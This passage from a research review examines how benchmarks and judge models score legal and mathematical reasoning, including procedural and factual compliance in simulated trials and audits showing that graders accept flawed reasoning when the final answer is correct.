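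Some benchmarks already combine the two approaches. In LEGIT, a response can earn points for deciding an issue only if it has covered that issue, and PLawBench makes points for reasoning depend on a correct sequence. A rubric could go further by requiring the few criteria that decide the case and adding up points for the rest. Experts would have to identify the decisive criteria for each case, including those that matter only if the response reaches a particular conclusion. This would add to their work, which already took about three hours per question for PLawBench.

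## Checking that legal reasoning follows procedure and the facts of the case

Suppose a landlord sues a tenant for three months' unpaid rent, and the correct ruling is that the tenant must pay. A model acting as the judge could order the payment without letting the tenant respond to the landlord's evidence. It could hear both sides but never check whether the landlord sued in time. Or it could follow the procedure properly but write that the tenant admitted the debt in a text message that isn't in the case file. The order is correct in all three trials, so scoring only the amount owed would mark all three correct.

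The first two faults are failures of procedural compliance, but they involve different kinds of procedure. Courts and agencies have to go through certain stages, such as hearing both parties before deciding, while a legal argument has to work through certain tests, such as whether the claim is in time. The invented message is a failure of factual compliance, which requires using the facts in the record without inventing, omitting or distorting them. Checking whether the cited law applies would catch none of these faults. A rubric for issue coverage might catch the missed time limit, but it would probably miss the other two.

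### Scoring a simulated trial

J1-EVAL, which Jia, Yue and colleagues introduced in *Ready Jurist One* (2025), tests whether a model follows the stages of a court case. According to Yang and colleagues, who used it to test their LawThinker system, it has 508 simulated settings based on real Chinese legal cases. Other participants, such as clients and defendants, reveal information only as the conversation goes on. There are six types of scenario:

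| Scenarios | Model's role | What the graders score |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about the law; advising on a case | Legal trainee | Yes/no answers and open answers |
| Drafting a complaint; drafting a defense | Lawyer | Format (whether the required parts are present and in order) and content |
| Civil trial; criminal trial | Judge | Procedure, reasoning, cited law, and the judgment or the charge and sentence |

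A civil trial has five stages: preparation, investigation, debate, mediation and decision. A criminal trial has only preparation, investigation and decision. A stage counts as complete only if the judge takes every mandatory action in it. The published procedure scores match the average of two percentages:

$$\text{procedure score}=\frac{\text{stages completed (\%)}+\text{mandatory actions taken (\%)}}{2}$$

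Suppose a civil trial has five stages, each with five mandatory actions. A model that takes four of the five actions in every stage completes 0% of the stages and 80% of the actions, so it scores (0 + 80)/2 = 40. A model that completes two stages and skips the other three also scores 40, with 40% on both measures, although its trial is much further from a proper one. Reporting the two percentages separately helps show this difference.

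J1-EVAL scores outcomes separately from procedure. For fines and prison terms, it measures the error on a logarithmic scale, so the score depends roughly on the ratio between the model's figure and the court's.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, often reached the right outcome without following the required procedure. It named the right charge in 81.2% of criminal trials but completed only 8.0% of the stages. Each trial has three stages, so at most 24% of its trials can have included a complete stage, and in at least 57% it named the right charge without completing any. Naming the charge may not have been difficult, since the prosecution normally names it at the start of a criminal trial.

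### LawThinker's three checks

LawThinker searches for statutes, past cases and court rules while it reasons. After every search, the software starts a verifier before the reasoning can continue. The verifier is the same language model with a separate prompt, which Yang and colleagues use to stop it from inheriting the assumptions of the main trace. It has tools for three kinds of check:

- **Accuracy of the law:** it looks up the cited article in a database of 55,347 provisions and reads the full text.
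- **Fit between law and facts:** it considers whether the facts meet the conditions of the provision. For a crime, these include who acted and with what state of mind.
- **Procedure:** it checks whether a trial is following the required steps, or whether a document has the required parts.

Looking up an article can expose an invented or misquoted provision, but it would not have caught the mistake that the researchers see in the child-support response, because Article 985 is real. Catching that mistake depends on the second check, which relies on a language model's judgment. The verifier also runs only after searches, so a bad inference that the model makes after its last search may go unchecked.

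Yang and colleagues report that LawThinker improved on direct reasoning by 24% and on workflow methods by 11%. Workflow methods give the model a set routine, such as making a plan and then carrying it out. Both figures are percentage-point differences between average scores. The 24-point gain is over the average of nine models, most of them much smaller than Qwen3-32B, the model LawThinker runs on. LawThinker scored about 12 points higher than Qwen3-32B reasoning directly.

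The average also hides a difference between process and outcome scores. All the results in this table come from Qwen3-32B:

| Score | Direct reasoning | Three workflow methods | LawThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Process** | | | |
| Format of complaint | 71.4 | 50.1–53.3 | 87.7 |
| Format of defense | 30.8 | 40.1–42.7 | 81.4 |
| Civil trial procedure | 42.5 | 38.0–40.5 | 50.3 |
| Criminal trial procedure | 33.7 | 23.8–24.3 | 41.5 |
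| **Outcome** | | | |
| Civil judgment | 16.7 | 21.6–23.8 | 28.5 |
| Criminal charge | 69.6 | 75.4–79.7 | 84.1 |
| Sentence and fine | 57.8 | 57.9–65.3 | 69.7 |

The workflow methods raised all three outcome scores, which covered judgments, charges and sentences, but lowered three of the four process scores. Yang and colleagues think the models brought in search results without checking them, and that this disrupted the procedure. That is plausible, but the workflow methods also changed how the models planned their work, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

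LawThinker's largest gains were in document format. One of its tools, which the other methods lacked, checks whether a document is structurally complete, and this is close to what the format score measures. A lawyer might well use such a checklist, but a better format score is little evidence of better legal reasoning. LawThinker still completed only 44.6% of the stages in civil trials and 33.3% in criminal ones.

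### Whether a step is lawful or merely leads to the right result

An earlier system also checks every step. As Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *LegalReasoner*, they trained a verifier on Hong Kong court cases to give each step three scores:

- **Correctness (c)** is high if the step agrees with the facts of the case and follows proper legal logic.
- **Progressiveness (g)** is high if the step moves the reasoning toward the final judgment.
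- **Potential** is the share of sampled continuations from that step that reach the court's actual decision, or K out of N.

The lowest of the three becomes the score for the step, and the system tries to correct any step below 0.5:

$$\text{step score}=\min\left(c,\ g,\ \frac{K}{N}\right)$$

Yang and colleagues object that this mainly checks whether steps lead to a correct conclusion, not whether the reasoning follows the procedure the law prescribes. The objection is fair for progressiveness and potential but less so for correctness. In the Veterans Affairs example, the false 30-day deadline would score close to 1 for potential, but if the verifier gave it 0.2 for correctness, the step would score 0.2 overall and the system would try to correct it.

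Taking the minimum can also penalize good reasoning. If a step is legally sound but favors the side that lost, most continuations may reach the opposite result to the court's. A step from a well-argued dissenting opinion could fail for this reason. None of the three scores directly tests whether the model omitted a legally required step, so Yang and colleagues are right that the verifier does not establish procedural compliance.

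When the verifier finds an error, LegalReasoner assigns it to one of eight types and applies a matching remedy. For instance, if the reasoning conflicts with the facts, the system links the step to the case materials and revises it. If the compensation is wrong, it recalculates the amount with a short program. Checking and correcting steps raised agreement with the court's decision to support or reject the claim from 74.5% to 80.3% on the Hong Kong cases. Shi and colleagues also compared the details of the predicted judgments with the real ones, and both tests showed that the checks improved the results. Neither test measured how many of the correct results still had unlawful reasoning.

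### The four tests of a free-speech case

The European Court of Human Rights works through four questions when someone complains of a violation of Article 10 of the European Convention, which protects freedom of expression:

1. Did the state interfere with the applicant's freedom of expression?
2. Did the law provide for the interference?
3. Did the interference pursue a legitimate aim, such as preventing disorder or crime?
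4. Was it necessary in a democratic society?

In the study of GPT-5.4 by Raina and colleagues, the law students also recorded whether each of these four steps was present, and a missing step received 0 for completeness. The researchers compared three prompts:

| Prompt | Steps present | Average completeness | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance on the steps | 96% | 3.95 | 82% |
| An expert's description of the steps | 100% | 4.45 | 77% |
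| Steps that the model inferred from the court's guide | 99% | 4.22 | 77% |

The model usually followed the four steps without being told to. It skipped the second step most often. Without guidance, that step was missing from about 10% of responses according to the students and 18% according to judge models.

The expert's description made the analysis more complete but did not improve the predictions. The drop from 82% to 77% is only one case out of 22, so it does not suggest that following the steps made the predictions worse. If the researchers had scored only the predictions, they would have had no reason to prefer the expert's prompt.

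### Passing only if every link is right

A stricter approach is to give each required step its own gold answer. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark unrelated to LawThinker, tests models on 14 tasks from environmental law enforcement in China. In one task, the model must identify a company's industry, its main violation, the legal basis for punishment and the penalty. For a drinks factory that releases wastewater through a hidden pipe, the model would have to choose beverage manufacturing, evading supervision, Article 83 of the Water Pollution Prevention and Control Law, and a fine.

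The instructions for this task require every link to be right, so a response with the correct fine but the wrong legal basis fails. However, Yang, Zhang and colleagues' general formula for tasks with several steps gives half of the score for the final result and half for the steps. Under that formula, a response with the right fine and two of the three earlier links right would score 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 ≈ 0.83.

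The five leading models scored between 80.1 and 85.3 on this task. Under the strict rule, a model that got each of the four links right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would score about 81 (0.95⁴). Under the other rule, a similar score could include many responses with a broken link, so interpreting these scores requires knowing which rule was used.

The strict rule can also fail a sound argument for the penalty. Article 83, as the benchmark quotes it, punishes discharges through hidden pipes without mentioning the industry. A model that labeled the factory a retailer would fail, although the label does not affect the case for the fine. The links are also multiple-choice questions, so a model that passes has chosen the right violation and the right law but has not had to explain how the law applies to the violation.

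### Sorting errors of fact

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, classify the errors of legal agents, which are models that plan, search and use tools over several steps. Their benchmark has 3,414 questions and tasks in Chinese law. Of its 27 types of error, four concern how the model applies the law to the facts:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented fact | The response mentions a divorce by agreement that does not appear in the case |
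| Omitted fact | The response overlooks that the defendant is a public official, and so misses a bribery charge |
| Fact matched to the wrong legal condition | The response finds good faith because someone did not know the truth, although the case states that they did |
| Confused parties | The response treats an agent as the person the agent represents |

The categories overlap. The third example contradicts the record, so a grader could reasonably call it an invented fact instead.

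Five other types of error concern court procedure: naming the wrong court, deadline, step, type of ruling or route of appeal. For example, a model might tell a defendant in a civil case that they have 30 days to file a defense when they have 15. Checking for these errors tests what a model knows about procedure. J1-EVAL also tests whether a model follows procedure when acting as a judge, since it could list the stages of a trial correctly and still skip one.

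Zhou and colleagues also use "procedural" in a third sense, for faults in how the agent works, such as forgetting earlier information or misreading search results. This group includes jumping from the facts to a judgment without analyzing the legal conditions, although in law that is a failure to work through the required tests.

A judge model read each agent's full record of steps and checked it against a list of possible errors. For questions with a definite answer, Zhou and colleagues then calculated how often a right answer came with at least one legal error:

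$$\text{rate}=P(\text{at least one legal error}\mid\text{right answer})$$

Across 18 combinations of model and framework, the rate averaged 68% and ranged from 61% to 78%. The corresponding rate for faults in how the agent worked averaged 37% but ranged from 7% to 85%.

These rates are for unusually hard questions. The researchers kept a question with a definite answer only if six other models had got it wrong in all four of their attempts. The 68% covers mistakes about authorities, legal concepts and procedure as well as facts, so it isn't a rate of factual errors alone.

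Some of the flagged errors are probably false alarms, too. The judge model agreed with legal experts on 86.9% of the decisions they checked. There are 19 types of legal error, and a single flag is enough to count against a response. If a grader wrongly flagged each type 5% of the time, it would flag at least one error in 62% of error-free responses (1 − 0.95¹⁹).

The benchmark also provides an outside test of LawThinker's framework. Zhou and colleagues ran five newer models with LawThinker and with ReAct, one of the workflow methods in the earlier comparison. Both frameworks gave the models the same legal tools, including those for checking citations and facts. With either framework, 88% to 94% of all responses contained at least one legal error, and the share was lower with LawThinker for only one of the five models. The forced checks therefore did not clearly reduce legal errors in this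 test. However, the questions were selected for difficulty, and Zhou and colleagues had adapted LawThinker to shorter tasks and removed its memory tools.

### Why compliance is hard to grade

A model may not have the record that the court had. Raina and colleagues describe a case about printouts and photocopies sent to a Turkish prisoner. The European Court accepted that the interference had a basis in law because the parties did not dispute it, but the model never received the submissions that showed this. The model reached a different conclusion on lawfulness, and a grader who compares it with the judgment cannot easily tell how much of the difference comes from faulty reasoning rather than missing information.

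Researchers can fill gaps in the descriptions of the facts. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 expand them, using the court's reasoning and judgment, until they contained enough to support the court's decision. They then removed cases in which the description gave away the result. This makes it fairer to expect the model to agree with the court, but it also makes the task different from a real judge's, because a judge has to decide from a record that nobody has filled in using the judgment.

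The facts may also be in dispute. In one WuYu-EnvLE-Bench case, an official report lists the phosphate in a livestock farm's wastewater at 0.87 mg/L, above the legal limit of 0.5. The farm's own monitor recorded an average of 0.31 that day, but its probe was about 2 meters from the official sampling point and had no calibration record. The model has to determine which evidence is more reliable, not just repeat what is in the file.

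GPT-5.5 scored 97.3 on extracting evidence from documents but only 26.4 on finding contradictions, where none of the five leading models scored above 29.1. The scores are low partly because a response passes only if it lists exactly the same valid and contradictory items as the gold answer and explains each conflict, even though the classification of some items is debatable. For example, the farm's manager said the farm had bought no treatment chemicals in the previous 30 days, but a purchase record shows two tons arriving two weeks before the inspection. The record could be false, or the manager could be mistaken. A model that weighed this evidence sensibly but classified one item differently from the gold answer would fail.

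An inference can be equally hard to distinguish from an invention. In another case from the benchmark, inspectors visited a seafood plant in March 2025 and found no registration for its wastewater on the national platform. The plant's legal representative said it had been processing octopus since 2024 and had not completed the registration. A response might state that the plant had operated without registration since 2024. No document contains that sentence, but it follows from the interview. Another response might add that the plant had been releasing wastewater into a river. This sounds just as plausible, but the representative said the wastewater was reused or taken away for disposal.

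A program that searches for matching sentences would find neither statement in the file. To tell them apart, a grader has to check what evidence supports each one. Requiring the model to cite the paragraphs it relies on makes this easier, but a real paragraph number does not show that the paragraph supports the claim. A model can also cover more of the important facts by citing more paragraphs. In the human-rights study, every paragraph number that GPT-5.4 cited was real, and it cited 81% to 86% of the available paragraphs on which the court had relied. But it cited about 21 paragraphs per case, compared with the court's 13.

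Finally, a required step may be present only in form. The three law students agreed on whether a step was present 97% of the time, but their agreement on its completeness was barely above chance (an alpha of 0.09). Raina and colleagues say this figure is low because most ratings were near the top of the scale, where chance agreement is already high. Judge models' completeness ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. Scoring only whether a step is present would make agreement easier, but it would miss steps that are present only in form.

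With the expert's prompt, GPT-5.4 examined at length whether the interference in the Turkish case was lawful and wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" finding it unlawful. An unlawful interference violates Article 10, so that finding should have decided the case. But the model moved on to the remaining questions and did not find a violation on this ground. A checklist would record the lawfulness step as complete, although its result had no effect on the decision. Likewise, if a checklist covers the stages of a trial, a model acting as judge could get credit for asking the tenant for evidence even if it then ignores the reply.

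## Whether graders notice faulty steps when the answer is correct

Checklists can miss a faulty step because no item covers it. Graders told to look for faulty steps can miss them too, especially when the answer is right. Many recent counts of unsound reasoning come from judge models, so the accuracy of those counts depends on how well the models detect it.

### Pass@k and CoT-Pass@k

Researchers often let a model attempt the same problem many times. Pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts gives the right answer. To calculate it, they collect n attempts, count the number c that are right, and work out the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n include at least one of those:

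$$\text{Pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Pass@k counts a lucky guess as much as a sound solution, so Wen and colleagues proposed CoT-Pass@k, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for the reasoning trace. It uses the same formula but replaces c with d, the number of attempts that have both the right answer and a trace that a judge model approves.

Suppose a model makes four attempts, two give the right answer, and the judge approves one of those two. Four attempts form six possible pairs. Only one pair has no right answer, so Pass@2 is 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. Three pairs leave out the approved attempt, so CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.50.

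When both get many attempts, a model without outcome training can match or overtake a trained one on Pass@k, which some researchers take as a sign that the training adds no new reasoning ability. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model led on AIME problems when measured by CoT-Pass@k, but this is evidence of better reasoning only if the judge rejects faulty traces. They ran the judge, a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, several times on each trace and reported results under three rules, which accept a trace if at least one, most or all verdicts are favorable.

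### An audit with planted errors

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested the judging step by planting errors. They took 720 solutions with correct answers from two small Qwen3.5 models, covering five sets of mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. A program then made four altered copies of each solution:

- **Wrong number in the middle:** it changes one number partway through the trace, usually by a small amount, and leaves the final answer correct.
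- **Missing ending:** it deletes the last quarter of the trace and puts the correct answer back at the end.
- **Wrong final answer:** it changes only the final answer.
- **Wrong answer throughout:** it replaces the correct answer with the same wrong number wherever it appears.

Three judge models assessed every version three times, and the majority verdict counted. One of them, R1-distill, was the judge that Wen and colleagues used. The judges' instructions, also from that study, were to put strong emphasis on the reasoning and to identify errors even when the final answer was correct.

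| Version of the solution | V4-Flash accepted | Qwen3.6 accepted | R1-distill accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| Wrong number in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Missing ending | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Wrong final answer | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The wrong number in the middle of the trace had no measurable effect on any judge's acceptance rate. Changing only the final answer cut acceptance by 75 points for V4-Flash and 64 for Qwen3.6. Those two judges accepted more solutions when the wrong answer ran through the whole trace than when it appeared only at the end, although running it through the trace makes more of the mathematics wrong. They seem to have checked mainly whether the trace and the answer agree. R1-distill did not follow this pattern, but it accepted most of the wrong answers.

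Requiring all three verdicts to be favorable did not solve the problem. Under this stricter rule, R1-distill accepted 36% of the unaltered solutions and 42% of those with a wrong number in the middle. It rejected many more solutions without singling out the faulty ones.

The planted number is a mild fault. The program did not change the later lines, which could still contain the right values, and the change may have looked like a typing error in a very long trace. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each altered number affected the steps after it. A lenient judge might reasonably forgive some of these slips, but leniency would not explain why two judges preferred a wrong answer that ran throughout the trace. The researchers also chose the original solutions because their answers were correct and did not have experts check the reasoning, so some unaltered traces may already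 have been unsound.

### Why a smaller gap does not show better reasoning

Taşaltı and colleagues also compared older and newer models on four of the problem sets. With 64 attempts per problem, the average gap between Pass@k and CoT-Pass@k was 19.7 points for the older Qwen2.5 models and 4.1 for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. The smaller gap could mean that the newer models rarely reach right answers by bad reasoning, or only that their traces are more often consistent with their answers, which is mainly what the judge rewards.

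Repeated attempts make the gap even less informative. When k equals the number of attempts collected, a problem adds to the gap only if the judge rejects every correct attempt. Suppose a model gets a problem right ten times, always by unsound reasoning, and the judge wrongly approves 30% of such attempts. If the judge's mistakes are independent, it has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of approving at least one attempt, which gives the model full credit for the problem.

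The judge approved 61.6% of the older models' correct attempts and 94.8% of the newer models', so it did respond to some difference between the generations. A second judge gave similar figures. The newer models may well reason better, but the audit cannot establish this because the errors it planted barely affected the judge's approval.

A high approval rate can also hide how little a judge filters out. If a share u of correct answers is unsound, and the judge approves sound traces at rate a and unsound ones at rate b, the unsound share of the approved answers is

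$$\frac{u\,b}{(1-u)\,a+u\,b}$$

Suppose 25% of correct answers rest on unsound reasoning, and the judge approves 95% of the sound traces and 90% of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 correct answers, it approves about 713 with sound reasoning and 225 with unsound reasoning, so 24% of the approved answers still rest on unsound reasoning. If it approved only 30% of the unsound traces, that share would fall below 10%.

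The token limit, which caps how much text a model may produce, also affected the scores, because a judge that reaches its limit before giving a verdict cannot approve a solution. Unfinished verdicts could account for up to 93% of the gap that one judge, Gemma 4, found on the Qwen3.5 models, which makes this gap weak evidence about the quality of the traces.

The audit weakens but does not overturn the evidence that outcome training improves reasoning. It weakens that evidence because the evidence relied on R1-distill. However, the metric still separated the older models, which belong to the family that Wen and colleagues studied, and the audit did not test whether the judge catches the natural errors in those models' solutions. The audit also covered only mathematics and did not use the strongest commercial models as judges.

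### Solutions designed to be right for the wrong reasons

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested leading commercial models. They altered problems and solutions to produce 1,001 cases with a correct answer and flawed reasoning. Some solutions relied on information missing from the question, some had their steps in random order, some lacked an essential step, and some used circular reasoning. Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, with instructions to reserve 3 for flawless work.

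Claude Fable 5 gave full marks to 16.6% of the solutions that had faulty reasoning but a correct answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 21.1%, and GPT-5 to 48.4%. When the answer was also wrong, every model gave full marks to fewer than 3% of solutions. Newer models did better than older ones, but even the best was much worse at grading faulty reasoning when the answer was correct.

In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The flawed solution cites invented rules, such as a "Law of Categorical Consistency", and says there must be 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation it did not contain. A human marker might also have given the solution some credit, because it does mention that 20 and its double make 60, which is a valid check of the answer but not a derivation.

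Other cases are also debatable. One solution gives 40 miles as the distance left in a bike trip after the first stop and 25 miles as the distance between stops, without writing out 40 − 15 = 25. Many readers would fill in that subtraction. The grading instructions required the models to penalize logical leaps and steps in the wrong order, so the models were more lenient than instructed, but that does not always mean they failed to detect the flaw.

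To test whether the correct answer caused the leniency, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. The models changed their verdicts in 51% to 87% of cases. This shows that the answer strongly affects the verdict, but a competent grader should reject a wrong answer even after forgiving a skipped subtraction. Better evidence comes from cases where a model flagged something odd and then made up a justification for it. DeepSeek-R1, for example, concluded that the student had performed the missing subtraction internally.

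*LogicGraph* (2026) found the same tendency in formal logic. In one example, a solution used two facts about something to conclude that it was controlled, but left out the rule linking them to that conclusion. A formal checker rejected the step, but the judge models accepted it. In law, this is like accepting an argument that goes from the facts to the result without stating a rule.

### Noticing an error and finding it

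Judges can also reject a solution without knowing what is wrong with it. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, then had a model rewrite one middle step so that it no longer followed. They gave three judges from 2025 two tests. In one, the judge saw the solution up to a particular step and decided whether that step followed. In the other, it saw the whole solution and had to locate any error.

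| Result | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One step at a time** | | | |
| Flagged the faulty step | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Flagged the original, sound step | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| **Whole solution** | | | |
| Reported an error in the altered solution | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Named the right step | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Reported an error in the original solution | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

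The judges had very high detection rates on whole solutions, but they also often reported errors in sound ones. If a quarter of solutions were faulty, only 44% of o4-mini's error reports would concern a faulty one. The judges were much better at telling sound work from faulty when they assessed a single step.

Unlike the judges in the audit, these judges reacted to planted errors. Differences between the tests could explain this. Mittal and Arike's solutions had a median of 13 steps, and a model had rewritten one step to break the logic. The audit changed one number in a trace that was often thousands of words long. Judges may therefore be useful for short arguments with a clear error but nearly useless for small errors in long ones.

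Omissions were harder to detect. Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps in the middle part of each solution and asked the judges to rate its completeness from 0 to 4. The average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3. A reference grader that could see the deleted steps gave 2.2, although that grader was GPT-4.1, one of the models under test.

### Judge models and lawyers

The clearest legal example comes from a Polish exam for members of the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), three models each wrote a judgment in the same practical case. The official examining committee and GPT-4o both marked the judgments, and GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

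| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1: committee / GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4: committee / GPT-4o | Bielik: committee / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Flow of the logic (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
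| **Total (100)** | **37 / 88** | **30 / 90** | **8 / 85** |

The pass mark was 50, so the committee failed all three texts and GPT-4o passed them comfortably. GPT-4o also barely distinguished the text by Bielik, a small Polish model, from the other two, although the committee considered it unintelligible. The committee and GPT-4o disagreed most about the legal provisions. The committee gave no points because the models had cited articles that do not exist or do not apply, while GPT-4o gave each model 28 out of 30.

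The committee considered the resolution in Claude's text formally correct but criticized the reasoning behind it, which misread a key provision and contradicted itself. GPT-4o gave this text its highest total.

The study covers only one case and three texts, and its judge model dates from 2024. The committee probably knew that AI had written the texts, which could have made it stricter. Its comments, as Karp and colleagues report them, also conflict. The committee faulted Claude for naming a panel of one member instead of three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several members when the case required one. Even so, a reliable grader probably wouldn't give 28 points to citations of articles that don't exist.

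Comparing several judge models might not expose such a problem. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four leading models used official rubrics to grade 23 models on Brazilian exams for judges. Their rankings were almost identical, with an agreement of 0.984, where 1 means identical. This suggests that the ranking depends little on which judge model a researcher picks, but the models could agree this closely even if they all overlooked inapplicable law in the answers.

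Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, tried to make a judge model work more like a lawyer. They interviewed four lawyers, who said they break an answer into separate assertions and check each one. In LeMAJ, a model does the same for answers to questions about contracts. It labels each assertion correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds any important point that the answer missed. The scores follow from the number of labels of each kind:

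$$\text{correctness}=\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct}+\text{incorrect}}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct}+\text{irrelevant}}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct}+\text{missing}}$$

The relevance score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. One answer about payment terms had two correct assertions, one irrelevant assertion and one missing point. It scored 100% for correctness but 67% for precision, recall and relevance.

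On the company's own contract questions, LeMAJ's relevance scores had a correlation of 0.37 with the lawyers' scores, compared with at most 0.17 for the other automatic methods. On questions about LegalBench contracts, LeMAJ's correlation was 0.35, compared with at most 0.25 for the others. LeMAJ improves on the other methods, but a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the lawyers' scores.

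LeMAJ could catch the false premise in the Veterans Affairs example. An answer with four correct assertions and the false 30-day deadline would score 80% for correctness, even though its conclusion about day 20 is right. But LeMAJ has no label for an inference that doesn't follow, so an answer whose assertions are all true and relevant could score 100% even if they don't support its conclusion.

### Human graders

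People can also let a good result influence their view of how someone reached it, which psychologists call outcome bias. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of risky decisions, some of them medical, and their outcomes. The students rated the thinking behind a decision more highly when it turned out well, although they knew everything the decision maker had known. Students who were asked whether the outcome should count said it should not.

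A right answer is some evidence of good reasoning, since sound reasoning usually produces right answers more often than faulty reasoning does. A grader who is short of time can sensibly take the answer into account. But a grader who reads a faulty step and excuses it because the answer is right is biased.

Sun and colleagues had 195 American adults grade solutions to grade-school problems. The participants marked down flawed solutions slightly less often when the answer was right (74.5%) than when it was wrong (80.3%). They did better than most of the models on flawed solutions with right answers, but not better than Claude Fable 5, which marked down 83.4% of a set that also included harder problems. When a solution lacked an essential step, the participants did little better than chance.

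Experts also disagree, often about how much a fault matters. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, the Thai examiner who objected to the missing section wanted to give the answer minimal credit. All three judge models also identified the omission but graded the reasoning acceptable, so their grades differed from the examiner's only because of how much weight the omission received. High agreement can be misleading too. The Korean lawyers' scores on LEGIT matched closely partly because half of the points depended on the court's order.

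Blind grading removes the bias that comes from knowing who wrote an answer. Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat* describes a Stanford-led study from June 2026 in which 16 American law professors wrote 40 questions that contract law students might ask, along with their own answers. They compared answers without knowing whether a colleague or an AI had written them. The professors preferred the AI's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. They flagged 3.5% of the AI's answers as harmful to students' learning, and 12% of their colleagues'.

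The result is strong evidence that law professors find AI answers more useful for teaching than their peers' answers, but a preference does not test whether each step is sound. A professor can prefer an answer because it is clearer or more complete, and has to choose one even when both are sound.

The harm flags are closer to a count of errors, but they include only the problems the professors noticed. If the professors noticed 90% of the problems in their colleagues' answers but only 25% in the AI's more polished ones, the true rates would be about 13% for their colleagues and 14% for the AI. Nothing in the report suggests this happened, and the AI answers may have had fewer faults. To find out, the researchers could have planted legal errors in both the colleagues' and the AI's answers and measured how many the professors caught in each.

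### What could make grading more reliable

Planting errors in solutions is the most direct way to test a grader, human or machine. Taşaltı and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a reasoning judge publish how it responds to solutions with correct answers but deliberately damaged reasoning. The test also needs sound solutions for comparison, because a judge that rejects everything would catch every planted error.

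The results can then be used to correct a judge's figures. If the judge approves sound traces at rate a and unsound ones at rate b, and approves a share A of all correct answers, the unsound share is

$$u=\frac{a-A}{a-b}$$

With a = 0.95, b = 0.90 and A = 0.9375, this gives the 25% from the earlier example. But the correction is only useful if the judge can tell the two kinds apart. With these values of a and b, a change of one percentage point in A would move the estimate by 20 points. If b were 0.30, the same change would move it by only about 1.5 points.

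Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A judge model that spots altered numbers may still accept a misstated principle, as the judge models in the EngTrace test did in at least two-thirds of cases. For law, the most useful planted error would be a real provision that does not govern the case but leads to the right result. For example, a solution could apply the 30-day deadline when a different one governs, and still correctly find that an appeal filed on day 20 is timely.

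A grader can also reject a faulty answer for the wrong reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) planted citations of technical documents that newer ones had replaced. When Gemini saw only the citation, it reported a problem in all 24 answers but gave the right reason in 11, so counting every complaint as a success would have more than doubled its score. Given the text of both documents, the leading judges gave the right reason in 37 to 46 of 48 cases. This is encouraging for legal work, where a judge model could receive the full text of the cited statute and the one that replaced it.

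A reference solution can also help, but the Polish exam shows that it is not enough, since GPT-4o had been given the correct legal analysis. A wrong reference does harm. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes a problem that asked for a proof of a partly false statement. A model gave a valid counterexample, and a judge model described the mathematics as correct but deducted points on the grounds that the problem had probably called for a proof. A legal judge model could likewise penalize a response for correctly rejecting a disputed gold authority.

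Hiding the final answer should make it harder for a judge to work backward from it, which could help because the judges in the audit relied so heavily on the answer. But the answer would be difficult to hide, since a trace often states its conclusion several times and a legal argument usually reveals which side it favors long before the end.

*GRACE* (2026), a dataset on Canadian law, uses a related method. Before reading an answer's conclusion, its judge model must work through the statute and, if the question applies the statute to facts, reach its own outcome. It must also name a specific defect whenever it gives less than full marks. Working through the question first should help the judge catch wrong conclusions. It may help less with correct answers that have faulty reasoning, because a judge that has already reached the same conclusion could treat the match as confirmation. Sun and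 colleagues often saw models solve a problem themselves, find that the answers matched, and then overlook the faulty steps.

Separate criteria make it clearer what a judge should check, but they do not guarantee that the judge checks it. When GPT-4o graded the Polish exam, it had a separate criterion for legal provisions and still gave all three texts almost full marks on it. Narrower questions seem more promising, such as whether a step follows from the previous ones. False alarms would still add up over a long solution, so a person would have to review the flagged steps. That is less work than reading every solution in full.

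## Whether a right legal result needs the right reasons

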